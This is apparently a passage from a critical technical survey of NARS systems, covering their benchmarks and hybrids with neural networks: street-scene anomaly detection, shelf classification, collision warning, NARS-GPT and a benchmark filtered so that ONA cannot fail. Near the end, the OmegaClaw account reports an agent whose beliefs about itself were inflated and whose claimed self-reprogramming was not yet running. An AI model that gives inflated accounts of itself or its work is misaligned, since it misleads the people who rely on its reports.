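VERSES's *AXIOM* compares a system of the same name with BBF and DreamerV3, two strong deep reinforcement learners, on ten simple arcade games. Each system had 10,000 steps per game, or about 12 minutes of human play, and ten runs. AXIOM learned from less data than either of the others and often played well long before the limit. When the colours changed mid-game, it added new object types and kept using the motions it had learned.

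VERSES designed both the learner, AXIOM, and the games, which it built out of single-coloured objects that move in simple ways and affect one another only when they are close. It acknowledges that AXIOM succeeds because its assumptions match how the games work. The deep learning systems had to learn from scratch that there were objects. The comparison shows how much the right assumptions help, and it is fair evidence against training a network from scratch on a small amount of data. It doesn't show how a pretrained model would perform, since that model would also start with a good representation of objects. VERSES names discovering such assumptions automatically as the next problem, and pretraining is one way to do that, though it takes a lot of compute.

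### NARS on public benchmarks

Nobody appears to have published an ARC-AGI score for any version of NARS, although NARS is designed to cope with unfamiliar problems on little evidence. ARC Prize's results table covers models from AI companies and includes no version of NARS, but ARC Prize also runs the *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which accepts results from outside researchers if their system is general-purpose and others can reproduce the score. The nearest equivalents for NARS are the public Gym tasks on which Beikmohammadi and Magnússon compared ONA with Q-learning, and the MiniGrid worlds in which Isaev tested NACE. Other tests, such as Johansson's conditioning experiments, use tasks that the experimenters set up themselves.

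The grid puzzles would be a hard place for NARS to start. It would need other software to find the shapes, because even a 20 × 20 grid has 400 cells and 79,800 pairs of cells. It would also need a better way to choose between rules. If "keep the largest shape" and "keep the blue shape" both fit all three examples, and each example counts as one unit of evidence, both rules have a frequency of 1, a confidence of 0.75 and an expectation of 0.875. NARS's truth values don't favor the simpler rule. ONA does give shorter statements more attention, but it would have to construct the right rule first, and in ARC-AGI-2 that rule is usually a combination of several. The logic's strength is handling conflicting evidence, which would hardly matter in puzzles whose rules have no exceptions.

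ARC-AGI-3 suits ONA better, since the player learns what its actions do and the game signals when it has reached the next level, which could serve as ONA's goal. ONA would have difficulty reaching that goal the first time. If a level needs one exact sequence of ten moves with four choices at each, random exploration will find it about once in a million tries. NACE is more promising because it already works on grids and soon stops exploring at random. Testing it on the 25 public games would be enough to show how far it gets without pretraining.

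## Applied projects that join NARS to neural networks

NARS reasons over statements in Narsese, its formal language, so other software has to translate a photograph or an English sentence before NARS can use it. In most applied projects, a neural network does much of this translation. For example, the network might report that object 12 is a car and is getting closer. NARS then combines the report with its beliefs and goals to produce an answer or a warning. In principle the two parts fit together well, because the network has learned to recognise cars from many pictures, and NARS can accept a new rule about cars at any time and show which beliefs led to a conclusion.

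### Watching a street for Cisco

In *A reasoning based model for anomaly detection in the Smart City domain* (2020), Hammer, Lofthouse and colleagues described a system that searches video from a camera on a building for events such as jaywalking. Two of them worked at Cisco, which supplied the object-tracking software.

A neural network called YOLOv3 finds people, bicycles and cars in each frame, and tracking software links the sightings of each object from frame to frame. The two steps take about 45 milliseconds a frame on a graphics processor, which is fast enough for 15 frames a second. The system lays a grid over the picture and rounds each object's direction to one of four diagonals. OpenNARS, the research version of NARS, receives statements such as "object 7 is a car" and "object 7 is in cell 31". If two objects come closer than a limit set by the operator, it also receives a statement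 that they are close.

OpenNARS uses these reports to label parts of the real video footage as street or sidewalk. Its designers gave it the rules that a place where a car appears is street and a place where a pedestrian appears is sidewalk. Each sighting adds evidence for one label, and the system chooses the label with the higher expectation. A single car is enough for a first guess, which later sightings can strengthen or overturn without retraining.

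This learning is also very simple. Neither rule produces negative evidence, so the system picks the label with more sightings, and a program that kept two counters for each cell would usually give the same answer. If the city closed the road to cars after 1,000 of them had passed through a cell, about 1,000 pedestrians would have to walk there before the system stopped calling it street, and until then it would report them all as jaywalkers.

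The warnings also come from hand-written rules. OpenNARS has a standing goal of being "informative". Under one rule, it is informative if it announces that a pedestrian is in danger when a car is close to them. OpenNARS therefore issues a warning to meet this goal, just as ONA presses a button to get food. An operator could add another kind of event with one more line of Narsese and no new example videos. Hammer and colleagues wanted to cover loitering and driving against the traffic, among other things, but had implemented only jaywalking and pedestrians in danger.

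Hammer and colleagues measured little of this. Their one performance curve comes from a simulator, where OpenNARS predicted the movement of traffic. The share of correct predictions fluctuated at first and then stabilised, at a level that depended on how heavily the scoring penalised near misses. For the real video, they write that the system had "no issue" with any of the examples in the dataset, but they don't count the events or the false alarms. The false alarms matter because a system that raised an alarm every minute would also catch most jaywalkers. They report no score on the evaluation protocol that came with the dataset, Street Scene.

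### Sorting rectangles on a shop shelf

Cisco later built NARS into a larger framework, the Deep Fusion Reasoning Engine. In *A Metamodel and Framework for Artificial General Intelligence From Theory to Practice*, Latapie, Kilic and colleagues (2021) say they needed it because earlier systems had trouble with real-time performance on large datasets. Their experiment used pictures of shop shelves and, unusually, no neural network. Conventional image processing found lines and patches of colour and drew rectangles around them. NARS then used four hand-written rules, such as "a rectangle that contains another may be a shelf", to classify each rectangle as a shelf, a product or neither.

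One scene had 152 rectangles, which came to 1,478 lines of Narsese. The reasoner did badly with this much input, with an overall accuracy of 46.3 per cent. Labelling every rectangle a product would have been correct for 107 of them, or 70 per cent.

Latapie and colleagues then added an attention mechanism outside NARS. It starts from a large rectangle, works through the neighbours in order of size, and gives NARS one region at a time. If NARS classifies the same rectangle differently in two regions, the system keeps the answer with the higher frequency and confidence. Accuracy rose to 94.7 per cent, and the system found 14 of the 16 shelves, up from three.

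Having fewer pairs of statements to combine helps to explain the gain. There are about 1.1 million possible pairs among 1,478 statements, but only about 109,000 within ten groups of 148, and a larger share of those concern neighbouring objects. The experiment suggests that the logic can sort out noisy and conflicting evidence when it gets a small, relevant portion at a time. NARS's own control mechanism is supposed to choose that portion under time pressure, but here Cisco's engineers had to choose it. Latapie and colleagues also blame the reasoner's rules for handling symmetric and transitive relations, which scrambled the structure of the input.

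The percentages appear to describe only that one scene, since they correspond exactly to 106 of 107 products, 14 of 16 shelves and 24 of 29 other objects. Latapie and colleagues report tests in four settings, however, with accuracy between 88.1 and 100 per cent. They claim "unprecedented accuracy" in their abstract, but they compare the system only with itself, with and without the added attention, and not with the obvious rival, a neural network trained to recognise products.

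### Warning emergency drivers

Police officers and other emergency workers have far more fatal collisions than the general public. *Neurosymbolic hybrid approach to driver collision warning* (Yun, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes an assistant meant to warn them of impending collisions. Yun, Lu and a third author worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Hammer and Wang were co-authors, and the US road-safety agency paid for the work. All the tests took place in CARLA, a driving simulator.

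A newer version of the same network, YOLOv4, detects vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights and signs, and radar measures how far away they are. NARS has rules written in advance, one of which amounts to "if a car is approaching from the side and I sound the alert, I will not crash". It also has the goal "not crash". When the network detects that object 12 is a car and that it is approaching, NARS combines the two facts into "object 12 is an approaching car", applies the rule, and sounds the alert.

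| Part of the system | What Yun and colleagues report |
|---|---|
| Network as supplied | Overlap with an object's true outline 0.31 (1 is perfect); farthest detection 60 metres |
| Network retrained on simulator images | Overlap 0.65; farthest detection 88 metres |
| Retrained network, looking only at the part of the image where vehicles are likely | Farthest detection 135 metres |
| Radar | Distance wrong by 4.7 per cent at 100 metres and 8.3 per cent at 300 metres |
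| Tracking | Spotted a weaving car up to 181 metres away |
| NARS | Sounded alerts in two scenarios, one of them 2.7 seconds before a crash |

Almost all the reported figures are for the network or the sensors. NARS was tested in two scenarios, one with a speeding car at a junction and the other with a weaving car coming up behind an emergency vehicle parked on the hard shoulder. These show that the parts work together, but not how often the system would miss a danger or raise a false alarm, or whether NARS did better than a few lines of ordinary code containing the same rules. If the weaving car was travelling at 60 miles an hour, it was about 72 metres away when the alert came, much closer than the 181 metres at which the tracking could detect weaving.

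Yun and colleagues write that NARS improves with experience, but neither scenario tested this. Learning could even cause a problem because crashes are rare. Nearly every alert would be followed by "no crash", so the system might learn to treat alerts as a good way to reach its goal, even on an empty road. Xu described this paradox of avoidance goals four years later.

None of these systems appears to have gone into regular use. Yun and colleagues leave tests with real users as a next step, and Latapie and colleagues write about moving from "proofs of concept and demos" to products. The collision-warning paper is the newest entry under "Application" in Wang's annotated list of selected papers, where he describes both it and the Cisco framework as projects that use NARS "with other techniques".

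### Translating English into Narsese

Language models can give NARS a much wider range of input than an object detector can. In Isaev and Hammer's *NARS-GPT*, OpenAI's GPT-4 translates a user's sentences into Narsese, and ONA stores them and reasons over them. The program uses embeddings to compare meanings, and when a new word is close to a term already in memory, it reuses the old term. This partly answers Funakoshi's complaint that NARS treats related terms as unconnected, although the measure of similarity comes from a neural network.

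To answer a question, the program adds recent or relevant memory items to GPT-4's prompt, each with a certainty, so the user can see what supports the answer. The certainty is the belief's confidence, and a belief with a frequency below one half appears in negative form, so the prompt doesn't show how mixed the evidence is. If 45 of 100 swans were white, the prompt would contain the claim that swans are not white, with a certainty of 0.99. A reader would take that as near proof, although the evidence is almost evenly divided.

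Errors can also arise when user input is translated into statements for ONA. *NARS-GPT inferences* (Y A, 2024), a post to the OpenNARS discussion group, gives an example in which a user described a fire. "John said there was a fire" correctly became a statement about what John said. But "John and Carl say they were terrified" became two facts, that John was terrified and that Carl was, with no record that these were their own claims. Each got a confidence of 0.9, equivalent to nine observations. Carl's claim that there was a fire "too" produced a new term, "there_was_a_fire_too", so ONA had no basis for detecting that the two witnesses agreed.

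The logic cannot repair such mistakes, because its confidence values measure the evidence for a statement, not whether the statement is a faithful translation. Small error rates also build up across sentences, so a translator that gets nine out of ten sentences right will translate only 53 per cent of six-sentence problems without a mistake.

The *NARS-GPT* page provides scripts for two tests and a version of GPT-4 without NARS for comparison, but it gives no scores. One test uses puzzles like the earlier one about the swans Lily and Greg, taken from bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of toy question that Facebook's researchers devised in 2015. Hammer (2015), in *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) solving the Facebook AI Research bAbI tasks*, had already applied NARS to all 20 kinds before language models could do the translating.

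### A benchmark that ONA cannot fail

In an April 2026 paper, Gabriel and Wang describe a set of 1,000 reasoning problems that Gabriel had put online in 2025. Each problem is written in both English and Narsese, and its answer is "true", "false" or "uncertain". In one problem, Jasiah values creativity and loves drawings, and anyone who does both is artistic. The question is whether Jasiah is not innovative. The right answer is "uncertain", because nothing connects these facts to innovation. The set has 400 easy problems, which need one or two steps of reasoning, 300 medium ones, which need three to five, and 300 hard ones, which need six to nine.

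The problems come from ProverQA, a collection that gives each one in formal logic. A fixed program, with no neural network in it, converts the logic into Narsese. ONA loads the result, runs 20 inference cycles and then receives the question. Its answer counts as "true" if the frequency is at least 0.50 and "false" if it is 0.05 or less. Anything in between, or no answer, counts as "uncertain". Gabriel and Wang kept a problem only if ONA's answer matched ProverQA's.

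This filter suits their purpose of having Narsese programs that are known to run and give the right result. It also means that ONA scores 100 per cent on the benchmark by construction. The number of problems the filter threw out would be more informative, but the paper doesn't report it. If the 1,000 problems came from 1,100 candidates, ONA reasons well about such material, but if they came from 10,000, it reasons badly.

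The filter also favours problems on which NARS and classical logic agree. Suppose a problem states that Anna is a baker and gets up early, and that Tom is a baker, then asks whether Tom gets up early. In classical logic the answer is uncertain. NARS can guess from Anna's case that he does, with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of about 0.4, as in the example of Greg the swan. NARS's supporters consider this ability to learn from a single case a strength. But the scoring ignores confidence, so the guess would count as "true", which is scored as an error, and the problem would be dropped.

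But because silence is treated as "uncertain", a garbled program that leads ONA to no conclusion is marked correct on every problem with that answer. Gabriel and Wang recommend reporting how many programs run, which would expose broken syntax but not a name spelled two ways in a program that runs.

The conversion also takes some shortcuts. A rule of the form "if A, then B or C" becomes two rules, "if A, then B" and "if A, then C", which together make a stronger claim. If a question has several parts and the program cannot translate it whole, ONA gets only the first part the program can translate. The filter keeps a problem when the shortcut did not affect its answer. Gabriel and Wang acknowledge the simplifications and add that a different number of cycles or different thresholds might change the results.

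So far the benchmark has hardly tested a model's ability to translate English into Narsese. The only model Gabriel and Wang trained was Phi-2, a small Microsoft model from 2023 with 2.7 billion weights. It learned to answer problems with A, B or C and never wrote Narsese. Gabriel and Wang call the pilot results encouraging but give no accuracy figure. Their paper also reports no score for the main task, in which a model reads English and writes a program that leads ONA to the right answer.

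### New notation and a new platform

Brady's DriftScript addresses the same barrier for human programmers. It replaces most of Narsese's arrows and brackets with words such as "believe", "goal" and "predict", and a small compiler translates these statements into Narsese. All 106 of Brady's compiler tests passed, and 12 sample programs produced exactly the same output from the reasoner as their hand-written equivalents. Across 15 samples, DriftScript used 36 per cent fewer symbols than Narsese but 68 per cent more characters in total. Brady notes that such counts do not measure how hard people find a language, and none of the tests involved users. DriftScript adds no new reasoning, and its default truth value is the usual (1.0, 0.9), so a careless statement gets as much weight as it would in Narsese.

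MeTTa-NARS is a version of NARS written in MeTTa, the programming language of Goertzel's AGI project Hyperon, partly so that NARS could share a memory with Hyperon's other components. *NARS implementation in MeTTa* (Isaev, 2024) reports that the early program could take seconds to work through a list of a few hundred items, so it limited its focus of attention to 100 concepts and its long-term memory to 10,000. The tests are six example files, including a game like Pong and a planning problem, which check that the functions work but do not measure how well.

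Isaev's dissertation then joined MeTTa-NARS to NACE, the program that learns rules in grid worlds, to control a simulated robot called the Explorer. Isaev describes the system as ready for tests on actual robots. NACE isn't a neural network, although Isaev calls it "sub-symbolic".

### Reports by the people who built the systems

The builders of these systems wrote nearly all the accounts of them. Their reports are good evidence that a design can run, that its parts can exchange data fast enough, and of what the builders were trying to do. The reports are especially credible about failures. Latapie and colleagues, for example, had no reason to invent a score of 46 per cent, nor Isaev to invent slow lists. But the reports are weak evidence of how often a system fails in general, because the builders chose the scenes, wrote the rules to suit them and decided what to write up. They also rarely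 include the comparison a sceptic would want, usually with something simpler.

A recent example is OmegaClaw, an agent whose first version Hammer wrote. According to *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, a developers' guide, a language model runs the agent and passes reasoning tasks to two formal engines, one for Non-Axiomatic Logic and one for Probabilistic Logic Networks. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel recounts a long exchange with an OmegaClaw agent, "Max Botnick", about a mathematical paper on honesty in machines that modify themselves. The agent pointed out a gap in the paper, which was that a system cannot correct a contradiction between beliefs it never compares. Goertzel agreed and revised the paper.

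The exchange is striking, but it doesn't show what the logic contributed, because a good language model might have written the same messages without it. Some details are also inconsistent. According to one message, five of the agent's seven beliefs about itself were inflated, and this came to light only when a colleague challenged them. According to a later message, the colleague had caught two of the seven. Goertzel states in his subtitle that the agent reprogrammed itself, but in its last quoted message on the subject, the agent describes the new checks as built but not yet running in its main loop. Goertzel acknowledges that the agent is far from human-level intelligence. Running it again with the logic engines switched off would better test whether they matter.

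### Complement or dependence

Wang holds that NARS can use neural networks and other techniques as plug-in tools, and he does not regard this as a concession. NARS performs an action by running the code attached to it, so a designer can attach an image classifier in the same way as a robot's arm, and NARS can learn from experience when the classifier is useful. On this view, NARS's intelligence no more depends on the classifier than an accountant's depends on a calculator.

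The Cisco and collision-warning systems do not quite fit this description. In both, the network runs continuously and passes all its output to NARS. NARS cannot control when the network runs or make it re-examine a doubtful object. In OmegaClaw the roles are reversed, and the language model controls when to use the logic as a tool.

A network in front of NARS also limits what NARS can learn. Openness to any new input is one of Wang's three requirements for an intelligent system, but the Cisco tracker passed on only people, bicycles and cars. A dog running into the road would never have reached the reasoner. Improving the network in the collision-warning project took 4,480 labelled images and a separate training phase, the method that NARS's supporters criticise. Language models ease the limit on input a good deal, since they can describe almost anything in words.

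Wang's longer-term aim was instead for a system to learn to see with the same machinery it uses to reason. His paper list summarises his view of perception as "subjective, active, and unified with other cognitive processes". In 2013 he published preliminary ideas for learning language in the same way. Thirteen years later, the projects that need sight or fluent English get them mostly from neural networks. This is reasonable engineering, but it leaves this part of the theory without much support.

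Some of Wang's students want to join NARS and neural networks more closely. In a talk at AGI-25's *NARS Workshop* (2025), Tangrui Li argued that translating a language model's output into logic afterwards takes many resources and copes badly with vague language. Li outlined two alternatives, both still proposals at the time. The first builds Non-Axiomatic Logic into the network itself, which should make its output consistent but leaves a structure that people cannot easily read. In the second, a NARS-based system watches a language model give a robot commands such as "go left", observes what the robot does, and gradually learns what the words mean. This is closer to Wang's original idea, with the language model acting as a teacher that NARS might eventually need less.

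For now, these projects mostly depend more on their neural networks than on NARS. The street-scene system would have no input without its detector, but a short conventional program could replace NARS by labelling the cells and issuing the same two warnings. NARS ought to matter more where reports conflict, sources differ in reliability and the system has to run for months, because it records how much evidence each belief has. None of these projects lasted long enough, or used messy enough information, to test that. Since the first of them, language models have also become able to keep notes with dates and sources and weigh them without NARS, so the comparison with plain GPT-4 that the NARS-GPT scripts allow would no longer be enough. A convincing test would give the same model the same stream of conflicting reports, once with ordinary notes and once with NARS as its memory.
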